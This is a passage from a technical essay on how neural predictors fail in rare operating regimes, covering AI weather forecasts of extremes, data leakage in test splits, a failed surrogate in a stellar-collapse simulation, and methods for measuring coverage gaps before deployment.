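The models could have extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai or learned from heavier rain in similar storms elsewhere. To find out which, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data that capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm in 12 hours but left the Dubai records unchanged. The forecast for the 2024 storm fell to slightly above 30 mm, while the predicted winds and pressures stayed accurate.

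The result is good evidence that GraphCast uses what it learned from other regions. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the cap replaced the strong examples with false ones, in which a powerful storm produces only 30 mm of rain. Removing those storms and retraining from scratch would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive.

Training on heavy rain elsewhere did not guarantee that a model would predict the amount accurately. For the five heaviest comparable rainfalls of 2020 to 2023, all above 90 mm, GraphCast predicted between 30 and 60 mm, although its training data included up to 126 mm. Part of this shortfall arises because squared error encourages a model to smooth out a peak when its position is uncertain. A third model, FuXi, illustrates this for Dubai, where it predicted about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead.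 Rarity cannot explain the difference, because the storm was equally rare in the training data for both forecasts.

In an engine fleet, fast accelerations recorded on one engine might similarly help a network predict them on another of the same design, even if the second engine has no such runs. The storms outside the tropics suggest that the physics must match for this to work, and that similar output values are not enough. Weather models learn from thousands of locations, whereas an engineering dataset may cover only two or three machines, so the same degree of transfer is far from certain.

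### Record-breaking temperatures and winds

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared 2020 values at every land location with the highest and lowest values for the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each location and time separately.

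Most of the AI models were more accurate than the European weather centre's physical model over all the data, but the physical model had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their predictions were capped near it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a systematic problem with extrapolation.

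Part of that pattern would appear even in a perfect forecast of the average outcome. Suppose forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and the outcome is $y$ when its normal value is $\mu$. Among cases selected because $y$ turned out high, the average shortfall of the forecast is

$$(1-\rho^2)(y-\mu).$$

With $\rho=0.9$, the forecast is 1.9 °C too low on average when the temperature turns out 10 °C above normal, and 3.8 °C too low at 20 °C above. Errors that grow with the margin therefore do not prove that a network has left its training range. The records are also specific to a place and month, so a January record may be an ordinary temperature for the same place in April, or for another place in January.

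Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. The AI models in the earlier comparison predict an average over possible outcomes, while the physical forecast simulates one outcome. They argue that a fair test should compare ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possibilities. In the idealised case above, however, a single simulation drawn at random from the possible outcomes has the same average shortfall as their mean, so the difference in forecast type may not explain all of the physical model's advantage.

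Wessel and colleagues compared the physical ensemble's forecasts of heat in 2022 with those of two AI ensembles, FGN and GenCast. They used the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Three days ahead, FGN's score for record heat was 24% better than the physical ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the forecast length, between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for FGN.

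A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's missed records to between 9% and 16%, about the same as FGN's. This suggests that many of the physical ensemble's misses came from too narrow a spread or a cool bias. The AI ensembles still had better Brier scores.

The ranking depends partly on the reference data. Results were mixed against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that Zhang and colleagues mainly used. Against 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles were better again, though by smaller margins. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but the results do show that such limits do not necessarily make AI forecasts of local heat records worse than physical ones. The cyclone experiment remains the stronger evidence for a failure to extrapolate, because it removed the whole regime from the training data in every region.

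### Accurate tracks but weak winds

The newer ensembles also forecast the paths of tropical cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) scored each ensemble by the probability it gave to the storm's observed position. FGN beat the physical ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, and GenCast did so on 78%. The paper excluded 12 other storms because at least one model produced too few recognisable tracks to score.

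FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. Both AI models largely preserved the relation between a storm's peak wind and its lowest pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. However, both underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate forecast lengths, while the physical ensemble's bias stayed within 10%.

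Location and structure therefore carry over to strong storms better than magnitude does. Likewise, when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data, the network still predicted tracks accurately but not intensities. They point out that a cyclone's path depends largely on the surrounding winds, which are not rare, so the network has many examples of them.

Neural networks can lose their advantage over physical models when a cyclone takes an unusual path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall but performed poorly on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

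The weak winds, too, are only partly a problem of extrapolation. The models learn from weather maps with grid points about 28 km apart, which smooth out the strongest winds near a cyclone's centre. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a model related to FGN on 20 terabytes of these maps and about 10 megabytes of data on nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The new model predicted intensity more accurately than a specialised regional hurricane model, although its inputs were still the coarse maps.

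The inputs therefore already contained useful information about peak winds, but the earlier models lacked a target that recorded those winds correctly. A slow temperature sensor can cause the same problem in an engine by smoothing out a brief peak. A network trained on the sensor's readings would underestimate the true peak no matter how many runs the engineers added.

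## Why ordinary testing hides the failure, and tests that reveal it

A network with any of these faults can still score well in testing. Engineers often assign windows to the training and test sets at random, which puts near copies of training examples in the test set. They then usually report one average over all test windows, most of which come from common regimes.

### Near copies in the test set

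If each window contains $L$ samples and a new one starts every $s$ samples, neighbouring windows share a fraction $(L-s)/L$ of their samples. For 50-second tyre windows that start one second apart, they share 98%. If a random 80% of the windows go into the training set, 96% of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in that set. A network can then do well on the test by recalling the outputs of the nearest training windows, which will not help it on a new run. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model benefits during testing from information it will not have in use.

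Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, compared two ways of splitting one recording of a bearing running until it failed. They trained the same network on each split to identify the stage of wear from a window of vibration data. When they split overlapping windows at random between training and test data, its accuracy was 99.9%. When they first cut the recording into 44 separate blocks and kept each block entirely in either the training or the test data, accuracy averaged 30% and ranged from 20% to 60% over five training runs.

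The example is extreme because Shamim and colleagues defined the stages purely by position in the recording, so a network can score well by recognising which moment a window comes from. Even the lower figure does not measure accuracy on a new bearing, because all the blocks come from one test.

The difference can be smaller when a model predicts a quantity. *Beyond Group Splits* (2026) reports errors in predicting the remaining shelf life of avocados. The mean absolute error was 1.76 days when images of the same fruit could appear in both the training and test sets, 2.30 days when all images of a fruit stayed in one set, and 3.60 days when the test fruit came from a storage condition absent from training.

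Repeating a random split does not reveal the problem. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) describes two families of models that predict a ship's fuel consumption from readings taken once per second. Over ten random splits, the standard deviation of each model's test error was below 0.08 litres per hour. When the models had to predict a period they had not trained on, the ranking of the two families reversed.

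Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, studied networks that locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings. Precision, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.14 higher on a random split than on a new phone, and 0.41 higher than on a new person. They treat the random-split score as an upper limit rather than an estimate of performance in use.

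A random split can be appropriate for other purposes. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models of a small drone, notes that such a split can sometimes measure interpolation. An engineer needs interpolation to reconstruct a few seconds of data lost to a sensor fault.

Engineers can test whether windows contain patterns specific to their run by training a classifier to identify the run from a single window. *Model validation in machine learning* lists success at this kind of task among the signs of leakage. This test would be useful for the wind-tunnel network of Smith and colleagues, who withheld the middle of every run but never a whole run.

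### Averages that hide a regime

Many studies report the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the measured values in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the mean scores 0. Suppose the outlet temperature in the test set has a standard deviation of 100 °C. A network is wrong by 60 °C in hot starts, which supply 0.33% of the windows, and by 5 °C everywhere else. Its $R^2$ is 0.996. If the error in hot starts fell to 5 °C as well, $R^2$ would rise only to 0.998.

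Calculating $R^2$ separately for each regime can mislead in the opposite direction, because $R^2$ depends on how much the output varies within the regime. In a steady regime where the temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, the same 5 °C error gives an $R^2$ of about −5. For this reason, *Beyond Group Splits* relies on the mean absolute error to compare storage conditions.

The choice of average can also change which model looks better. Shi and colleagues compared two methods of recognising human activity from a sensor worn on the thigh. Accuracy, which counts every window equally, did not clearly separate them. One method was ahead by 13 to 18 points on macro-F1, which gives rare and common activities equal weight.

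### A surrogate that failed once it ran live

*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (Thümmler and Kuroda, 2026) describes a network that scored well on its test but failed in use. The network was a surrogate, meaning it replaced a slow calculation inside a simulation of the collapsing core of a massive star. The simulation divides the star into cells. At every time step, a solver calculates how neutrinos exchange energy and momentum with the matter in each cell. The equations are stiff, meaning some quantities change much faster than others, so the solver has to approach the answer by repeated approximation.

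The network predicted a cell's state after the exchange from its state beforehand. It had 1.8 million parameters and was trained on 2.74 million records, but all the records came from one run of a collapse simulation.

Thümmler and Kuroda held back a random tenth of the data in contiguous blocks, to keep neighbouring records together. On these blocks, $R^2$ was 0.982 for the electron fraction (the number of electrons per proton or neutron) and between 0.87 and 0.94 for the changes in radiation, energy and momentum. They consider these scores optimistic, because successive states in a single collapse are nearly alike. On a second simulation of the same star at higher resolution, $R^2$ stayed between 0.90 and 0.98 for the electron fraction but fell to between 0.06 and 0.32 for the change in energy.

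They suspected a lack of variety in the training data, so they trained the network on both resolutions together and tested it on a held-out dense regime. $R^2$ for the change in energy fell from −0.08 to −0.92, and they conclude that more data of the same kind does not help. The target may explain part of this result. The energy did not change in 59% of steps, and the typical change was about 5,500 times smaller than the network's error. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether adding runs helps for a quantity that a network can learn.

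When the network replaced the solver in a running simulation, the simulation crashed within two steps, out of the 53,203 it needed to finish the collapse. A small error in the predicted energy had made the density fall a hundredfold. Thümmler and Kuroda fixed this error by having the network predict entropy and calculating the energy from known physical relations, which extended the run to 102 steps. The remaining failure was a slow closed-loop drift, in which the network's inputs moved 73 times farther from the real data than real states lie from one another.

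Test error did not predict which networks would last longest. Networks trained only on the two densest cells had a larger error in electron fraction than networks trained across the whole star (0.150 against 0.023), yet they lasted longer, with a median of 75 steps against 21. Within each group, test error had no clear relation to how long a network lasted. In all five trainings, the networks trained on the densest cells failed in the outer region, which was missing from their training data, and those trained across the whole star failed at the dense core.

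Thümmler and Kuroda also tried a gate, a check that measures how far a cell's state lies from the training data and hands unfamiliar cells back to the solver. The gate kept the simulation running for more than 1,000 steps, but it handed back a median of 96.8% of the cells. Let $g$ be the cost of the check and $r$ the cost of the network, both relative to the solver, and let $d$ be the fraction of cells handed back. The cost per cell, relative to using the solver alone, is

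$$g+d+(1-d)\,r.$$

With $g=0.391$, $r=0.17$ and $d=0.968$, this is 1.36, so the gated calculation took 36% longer than the original. The calculation accounts for only 12% to 17% of the simulation's running time, so the whole simulation ran at 0.94 to 0.96 times its original speed. To match the original speed, the gate would have to hand back no more than 53% of the cells. A better network barely changed the share. When run without the gate, one network lasted four times as long as another before failing, but with the gate, 98.1% of its cells were still handed back, compared with 99.7% for the other.

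The gate also failed to keep the simulation accurate. In a run where the solver handled 99.88% of the cells, the central density was 19.9% too low after 6,000 steps, although nothing crashed. The gate detected large errors almost perfectly but was poor at detecting the small, consistent errors that accumulate.

All the live tests used one simulation code and one star. The argument about computing time also matters less for a virtual sensor, which is seldom built to save time. The evidence about testing is more widely relevant, because many engineering predictors are also trained on a few long recordings and then run in closed loop.

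### Splitting by run and by regime

The right test depends on what the predictor will face in use.

| Test | Question it answers | Runs it needs | Main cost with few runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-level split | How accurate is the network on a new run of a known regime? | At least two in that regime | The network cannot learn from the held-out runs |
| Leave-one-run-out | The same, with each run tested in turn | At least two in that regime | One training per run |
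| Leave-one-regime-out | How accurate is the network in a regime it has never seen? | At least one in that regime, plus runs of others | One training per regime |
| Closed-loop replay | Do errors build up when the network uses its own outputs? | The held-out runs from any test above | Computing time |
| Error by regime and phase | Where does the network fail? | The same held-out runs | Each figure rests on very few runs |

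For a run-level split, engineers label every run with its regime and assign each whole run to the training or test set before cutting any windows. They should choose test runs from each regime deliberately, because a random choice may include no rare ones. They then use only the training runs to select the network's inputs and calculate any scaling constants. If the predictor must work in later test campaigns, they should hold out a whole campaign. In the helicopter study, a test set containing only flights from 2016 would have missed the large errors of 2018.

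Windows from the same test run remain related even when the data are split by run, so engineers should average the error within each run before comparing models. Shi and colleagues simulated comparisons between two equally accurate models on new people. Treating windows as independent falsely showed a difference 72% of the time. Comparing one average per person reduced this to 5.5%, close to the intended 5%.

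If there is only one long recording, engineers can split it into blocks and leave a gap between them. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) did this with recordings from a scaled-down reactor cooling loop. The network used 60 seconds of history to predict the next 10 seconds, so a gap of 70 windows, one second apart, kept any sample from appearing on both sides.

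They then tested the chosen network on two complete transients unlike any in the training data. Its mean absolute error, averaged over 77 temperatures, pressures and flows, was 7.06, compared with 2.91 on its training windows. The difference reflects both ordinary overfitting and the effect of unfamiliar conditions. Testing the network on a held-out run from familiar conditions would separate the two.

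Splitting data into blocks has its own drawback when data are scarce. Shamim and colleagues first tried 16 larger blocks, which left only two or three blocks for testing. Some test sets then had no examples of one or more stages of wear, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 65%.

Leave-one-run-out testing withholds each run in turn and retrains the network on the others, which makes fuller use of a small dataset. *Charging Phase Health Indicators for Battery State-of-Health Estimation* (2026) did the same with four whole batteries and found an average error 119% higher than with ordinary cross-validation. Part of the increase was probably due to having only three batteries left for training. The average signed errors for the four batteries were −0.16%, −2.55%, +2.61% and +2.56%. Their mean is 0.6%, so a single pooled figure would have hidden the bias in three of the four.

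Leave-one-run-out testing on the 14 turbine starts would require training a single network 14 times. Each test on a cold start would leave five other cold starts for training, but each test on a hot start would leave only one other hot start. The hot-start tests would therefore tend to underestimate the accuracy of a final network trained on both hot starts. Engineers who also use held-out runs to choose a model or decide when to stop training need a third hot start. Otherwise, they must make these decisions and test the network on the same run, which makes the result too favourable.

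Leave-one-regime-out testing withholds every run of one regime from training. Here, engineers would train on the 12 cold and warm starts and test on the two hot starts. *Residual-Corrected Equivalent-Circuit Model with Universal Differential Equations for Robust Battery Voltage Prediction* (2026) describes a similar test, in which models train on one driving pattern at 25 °C and then, without retraining, predict battery voltage over complete cycles at other temperatures or with other driving patterns.

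The result of a test on withheld cases depends on how closely the remaining training cases resemble them. *A Residual Learning Approach for Unsteady Aerodynamic Load Prediction* (2026) tests an LSTM by withholding one case at a time from each family of motions. Nearby training cases helped the network in some tests, and sparse coverage of Mach number affected others. If similar cases stay in the training set, the test mainly measures interpolation. To test how the network performs in a new regime, engineers have to withhold the similar cases too.

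Comparing the two kinds of test can show what a single rare run contributes. If the error is high when both hot starts are withheld from training but low when only one is, the hot start left in training helped the network predict the other. If the error is high either way, the network may need more hot starts in training or an additional input variable.

This comparison is impossible for a regime with only one run. If engineers train the network on that run, they have no other run from the regime to test it on. If they withhold the run, they learn how the network performs without any example of the regime. They can then add the run and retrain, but the final network's accuracy in that regime remains unknown. Splitting the run between training and testing shows only how well one part of that day's recording predicts the other.

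### Closed-loop replay

In a closed-loop replay, the network receives the recorded external inputs of a held-out run, such as fuel flow and air temperature. It starts from values that would be available in use and then receives its own outputs in place of measurements. Engineers should compare the whole predicted curve with the recording, because a prediction can drift far without becoming obviously wrong, as the density did in the gated simulation.

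Replaying recorded data requires no extra runs, but it cannot show what happens when the prediction influences the machine. If a controller acts on the predicted temperature, a wrong prediction will change the fuel flow, but the fuel flow in a recording is fixed. Engineers need a simulator or a test bench to check this effect.

Testers should also try several trained networks and use the software they intend to deploy. Thümmler and Kuroda ran one trained network through two implementations whose outputs agreed to within $10^{-15}$ at each call. One simulation passed 2,000 steps, and the other crashed at step 293. A stable machine would amplify such differences much less, but the check takes little effort.

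After any change to the training, engineers should repeat the replay in every regime. Thümmler and Kuroda expanded the training data with states that the network had reached in closed loop. Early in the collapse, this increased survival from 102 steps to as many as 557, but in the later phase, after the core had rebounded, it reduced average survival from 64 steps to 6.

### Error by regime and phase

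An average over a whole start can hide a large error in a short phase. If a network is wrong by 60 °C for the first 10 seconds of a 300-second start and by 5 °C afterwards, its average error is 6.8 °C. Reporting the phases separately makes the 60 °C error visible. Events such as light-off make better phase boundaries than clock times, because light-off may occur a few seconds later in one start than in another.

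For each phase, engineers can report the mean absolute error, the mean signed error and the largest error. The mean signed error helps reveal a constant offset like the one in the helicopter flights. If operators will rely on predictions during the opening seconds, which the turbine study left out of its scores, engineers should include those seconds. Three start types with four phases each would give 12 sets of figures, and those for hot starts might rest on a single run, so engineers should report the number of test runs beside every figure.

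### A score that gives rare values equal weight

Researchers in imbalanced regression usually report errors separately for common and rare output values. They divide the output range into bins and call a bin many-shot if it has more than 100 training samples, few-shot if it has fewer than 20, and medium-shot otherwise. Puetz and colleagues argue that these thresholds, which come from classification, are arbitrary for a continuous quantity. Reporting one score for each of the three groups also provides no rule for choosing between a model that is better on rare values and one that is better on common values.

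A group can also be empty, as the medium-shot and few-shot groups are for battery charge. A group that has samples may still represent the rarest values poorly. For PM2.5, a measure of fine particle pollution, the few-shot range runs from about 300 to 1,000, but most samples are near the lower end. The few-shot error of 160 is therefore a poor guide to the error at the most severe pollution levels.

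Puetz and colleagues instead use the balanced mean absolute error, a measure from earlier work that divides the output range into $K$ bins of equal width and gives every bin equal weight:

$$\text{bMAE}=\frac{E_1+E_2+\dots+E_K}{K}.$$

Here $E_k$ is the mean absolute error over the test windows in bin $k$. For PM2.5, the balanced error (bMAE) is 185, higher than the few-shot error. To compare tasks with different units, they propose the balanced mean absolute scaled error (bMASE), which divides the network's bMAE by the bMAE of always predicting the median training output. A bMASE below 1 means the network does better than this constant prediction.

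On the nine virtual-sensor tasks, the ratio of balanced to ordinary error ranged from 1.06 for battery charge to 4.8 for PM2.5, and was 3.4 for the sideways speed of a racing car at the Monterey track. Puetz and colleagues then tested six methods designed for imbalanced data. Without them, the balanced error (bMASE) averaged 0.216 over the nine tasks. Four methods reduced it, the best to 0.173, and two increased it, one of them to 0.331.

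Puetz and colleagues found instability in sparse bins for PM10, and it appeared across the tasks. Bins with fewer samples tended to have errors that varied more from one training to the next, with rank correlations between sample count and variability of −0.57 to −0.95. Some of this pattern would appear even if the networks were equally stable everywhere, because an average over a few windows fluctuates more than an average over many.

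Balanced scores do not correct for leakage. Brandt and colleagues built the heart-rate task from 15 people's data. The test set contains 12,940 of the 64,697 windows, almost exactly a fifth, which suggests that the data were split by window rather than by person. If so, the test errors probably understate the error on a new person, however the bins are weighted.

Any measure based only on output values, including a balanced score, can miss a rare regime such as the hot start. Engineers who have labelled their runs by regime can use the same formula with regimes in place of bins. But if the test set has one hot start and six cold starts, the hot start would count as much as all six cold starts together, so one unusual run could determine which model scores best.

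## Measuring coverage gaps before deployment

A held-out test can score a network only on regimes that someone has recorded. To find the missing regimes, engineers have to compare the training runs with a description of how operators will use the machine, which they should write before looking at the data. Aviation engineers call this description the operational design domain (ODD). According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the ODD sets out the conditions in which a model must work as expected and guides how its training data are selected and collected.

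Ranking recorded outputs by rarity is a poor way to measure coverage gaps. *Instance Hardness–Based Relevance for Imbalanced Regression* (Leitao, Avelino and colleagues, 2026) points out that when outputs cluster around two values, the usual relevance score treats the sparse region between the clusters as ordinary. The paper instead scores each example by how badly a set of models predicts it. Across 29 datasets, the two scores were mostly correlated, but many examples with ordinary output values were still hard to predict. A difficulty score can therefore reveal problems that a rarity ranking misses, but it requires a measured output for every example, so it cannot identify a regime with no runs.

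### Counting runs in each cell

Engineers can begin by listing every variable that might change how the output responds to the inputs. For a turbine start, these include the air temperature, the type of fuel and the time since shutdown. The list also needs rates of change, because slow and fast accelerations pass through the same fuel flows, and the machine's prior state, such as a period at high power just before a load change. Variables that the network does not receive belong on the list too, if they are logged. For example, engineers can use a log of shutdown times to find out that the training set has no quick restarts, even if time since shutdown is not an input to the network.

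The next step is to divide each variable into ranges narrow enough that the output changes little within each one. Suppose hot metal raises the outlet temperature by 60 K immediately after shutdown, and this effect decays with a time constant of ten hours. Boundaries at 4 and 11 hours give three ranges, and the effect changes by about 20 K in each. If the first 24 hours were divided into equal thirds instead, the effect would change by 33 K in the first range.

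The table shows how 20 recorded starts might fall into the resulting cells.

| Time since shutdown | Air below 10 °C | Air 10 to 20 °C | Air above 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 11 hours | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Over 11 hours | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Each entry is the number of runs, not windows. If a variable changes during a run, as fuel flow does, the run counts once in every cell it passes through.

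Checking each variable's minimum and maximum would not reveal a missing combination of conditions. Suppose 20 recorded starts cover air temperatures from 2 to 31 °C and shutdowns from 1 to 90 hours. A restart after two hours in 5 °C air is inside both ranges, even if no recorded start resembles it. A histogram of each variable has the same weakness, because it shows how often each value occurs but not which values occur together.

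Each added variable multiplies the number of cells. Five variables with three ranges each give 243 cells, and if all five stay fixed during a run, 20 runs can fill at most about 8% of them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to shorten the list by merging related variables, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and removing combinations that are physically impossible or cannot affect safety. In its case study of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for example, aircraft far apart in altitude cannot come into conflict when they are seconds from their closest approach. The method reduced the space to be checked by roughly 60% and produced a list of the cells that were still empty.

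They keep any combination whose importance is uncertain, and would remove one just for being unlikely only with the certification authority's agreement. This precaution is sensible when the purpose is to find rare regimes.

Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains a single data point. That is a weak standard for recorded runs, since the point may come from a few seconds of one start. They also stress that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. Similarly, in software testing, running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if the line corrupts the program's state and the corruption reaches an output.

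If the full table is too large, engineers can check every pair of variables instead. Five variables form ten pairs with nine cells each, for a total of 90 cells, and each run fills ten of them. Checking pairs would reveal the missing quick restart in cool air, but not a missing combination of three conditions, such as a quick restart in mild air with fast loading, if each pair of those conditions appears in some run.

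### Comparing the runs with intended use

A table can have no empty cells and still give too few runs to a condition that will be common in service. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, distinguish completeness, which means that the data include all the required combinations, from representativeness, which means that the data follow the intended distribution. They measure representativeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

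$$D=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ is the intended share of range $x$ and $Q(x)$ is its share of the data. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent, up to 0.15 as good, up to 0.30 as moderate, up to 0.50 as poor and anything higher as a failure. These are their own guidelines and have no regulatory force.

The three ranges of shutdown time account for 10%, 40% and 50% of the 20 starts. If the plant expects 30%, 30% and 40%, the divergence is 0.154, just inside the moderate band. Part of this could be chance. For $k$ ranges and $n$ independent runs drawn from the intended distribution, the average divergence is about $(k-1)/(2n)$, which is 0.05 here. The bands are therefore less informative for 20 runs than for the large simulated datasets of Stefani and colleagues.

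A good score can also hide a missing regime. An empty range would make the formula divide by zero, so the method gives each empty range a share of one in a million. If a regime that makes up 1% of intended use is absent and everything else is in proportion, the divergence is 0.08, which counts as good. If the absent regime makes up 5%, the divergence is 0.49, which counts as poor. The method also compares one variable at a time, so the score alone cannot reveal an empty combination of ranges. Engineers should therefore read the list of empty cells alongside any overall score.

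### Regimes missing from the list

The list itself may be incomplete. Suppose that runs are independent and drawn at random from future operation, and that a regime makes up a share $p$ of that operation. The probability that $n$ runs include no example of it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a regime accounts for 5% of runs, the chance that 20 independent runs contain no example of it is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If 20 runs do contain no example of a regime, its true share could still be as high as 14%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

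Several rare regimes can together make up a substantial part of operation. If ten regimes each account for 1% of runs, a training set of 20 runs will miss about eight of them on average. The next run then has about an 8% chance of belonging to a regime absent from the training set.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, gives this chance without a list of the missing regimes. It divides the number of regimes seen exactly once, $N_1$, by the number of runs:

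$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}}=\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

The proportion of runs whose regime appears in no other run estimates the chance that the next run will belong to an unseen regime. This works because, if each run is set aside in turn, only those runs would have been new to the rest. If three regimes appear once each in 20 runs, the estimated chance is 3/20, or 15%.

The table of starts also has three cells with a single run. Its only empty cell is for quick restarts in cool air, so the 15% would be an estimate of how often those occur. Engineers could work that out more precisely from the plant's schedule. The estimate is more useful when they cannot list the regimes in advance. They can then label each run by what happened in it, such as a sticking valve or a delayed ignition, and count the labels that occur once.

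With so few runs, the estimate is rough, and one more label seen only once would raise it from 15% to 20%. It also depends on how finely engineers divide the regimes, reaching 100% if every run gets its own label. An estimate of zero does not prove full coverage, since two runs from each of ten regimes would give zero even if an eleventh regime existed.

Test campaigns usually break the assumption of random runs because engineers choose the conditions, postpone tests in bad weather and avoid risky manoeuvres. They may also record everything in one season on one new machine. The Good–Turing estimate is zero by design if the test plan runs each condition twice, and 100% if it runs each condition once. For the AW189 helicopter, an estimate from the 2016 flights could not have accounted for the changes that appeared in 2018.

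Operating logs are often a better source for these counts. A plant may log the time, air temperature and fuel schedule of several hundred starts but record all the training signals for only 20. Engineers can apply the Good–Turing estimate to the logged starts, then check how many of the regimes in the log also appear among the 20. This still assumes that the plant will operate much as it did during the logged period.

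### Distance from the training runs

Tables become impractical for a network with many inputs. Ho, Citrin and colleagues (2021), in *Neural network surrogate of QuaLiKiz using JET experimental data*, trained networks to imitate a simulation of turbulence in fusion plasmas. An earlier version had used a grid of about 300 million input combinations. Adding five inputs to that grid, with only three values each, would have increased the total to more than 70 billion. They instead took combinations from experiments at JET, a fusion device in England, which reduced the number to about 34 million. Unlike the grid, this training data had no clear boundaries, so they needed another way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

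One way is to measure how far a new input lies from the training data. The simplest version scales every input to a comparable range and finds the distance to the nearest training example. The distance needs a reference before anyone can call it large or small. *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), which concerns models that produce environmental maps, defines a dissimilarity index

$$\mathrm{DI}=\frac{d}{\bar d},$$

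where $d$ is the distance from the new point to its nearest training point and $\bar d$ is the average distance between all pairs of training points. In one of its examples, these are 2.46 and 2.29, so the index is 1.07.

The method then calculates the same index for every training point and uses these values to set a threshold, which *waywiser* (2023) describes as their 75th percentile plus 1.5 times their interquartile range. If the middle half of the training values lay between 0.2 and 0.4, the threshold would be $0.4+1.5\times0.2=0.7$. New points below the threshold are in the model's area of applicability, where the model's error should resemble the error measured in testing.

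Each training point's nearest neighbour must come from a different cross-validation fold, one of the groups that engineers hold out in turn during testing. For machine recordings, each fold should contain whole runs. Otherwise, the nearest neighbour of almost every window would be the next window of the same run, so the training distances would be close to zero and the threshold would reject nearly every new run.

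*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) explains that the index depends only on the nearest training point, so it cannot distinguish a region with one isolated point from a densely covered one. This weakness matters for rare regimes. To address it, the package also counts the training points within the threshold distance. Engineers with machine data could count the separate runs within that distance, because a thousand nearby windows may all come from one hot start.

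The Mahalanobis distance uses the correlations between inputs. For an input $x$, it is

$$D=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training inputs and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. Suppose fuel flow and shaft speed have a correlation of 0.9. A point with both values 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of 1.5. If fuel flow is 1.5 standard deviations above average and speed is 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, because the two rarely move in opposite directions. A minimum–maximum check would probably accept both points.

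The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the training data form a single cloud around the mean. If a training set contains only very hot and very cold starts, a start halfway between them gets a small distance because it lies close to the mean, even though no run is near it. The nearest-neighbour distance would detect this gap. The Mahalanobis distance also requires enough data to estimate every correlation. A tyre window has 550 numbers, many nearly identical to adjacent ones, so engineers would first have to reduce it to a few summary values.

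Every distance measure depends on which inputs it includes and how they are scaled. If the network has many irrelevant inputs, ordinary variation in them can hide a large change in the one that matters. If the important variable is missing, the distance can be close to zero even when the prediction is badly wrong. A measure based on air temperature and fuel flow would place the hot and cold turbine starts close together.

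The gate that Thümmler and Kuroda added to their stellar-collapse simulation used distance from the training data. It caught large errors but missed many of the small ones that accumulate, so distance can be a good warning of gross failure without reliably indicating the size of the error.

### Disagreement among networks

Another approach is to train several networks from different random initial weights and compare their predictions. The predictions can differ more where training examples are scarce, so a large spread suggests a coverage gap.

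Ho and colleagues trained ten networks for each of 25 outputs, such as the flow of heat carried by ions. All ten had the same structure and were trained on the same data from 2,135 plasma discharges. The researchers used the average of the ten networks' outputs as the prediction and the standard deviation as the warning signal.

To test it, they started from input values near the densest part of the training data and varied one of the 15 inputs at a time, moving into regions with few examples. They ran the original simulation at the same inputs to get the correct answers. Error and disagreement both grew as the data thinned out. The evidence is a set of plotted curves, with no figure for how accurately disagreement predicts error. It also comes from an unusually favourable case, with millions of examples and a simulation that could supply the right answer anywhere.

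They then removed the input that describes how the plasma's rotation speed changes with position and retrained the networks. The predictions became worse, and the networks' disagreement no longer closely followed the density of the data. Without that input, examples with the same remaining inputs could have different outputs, so the disagreement reflected this ambiguity as well as the shortage of data.

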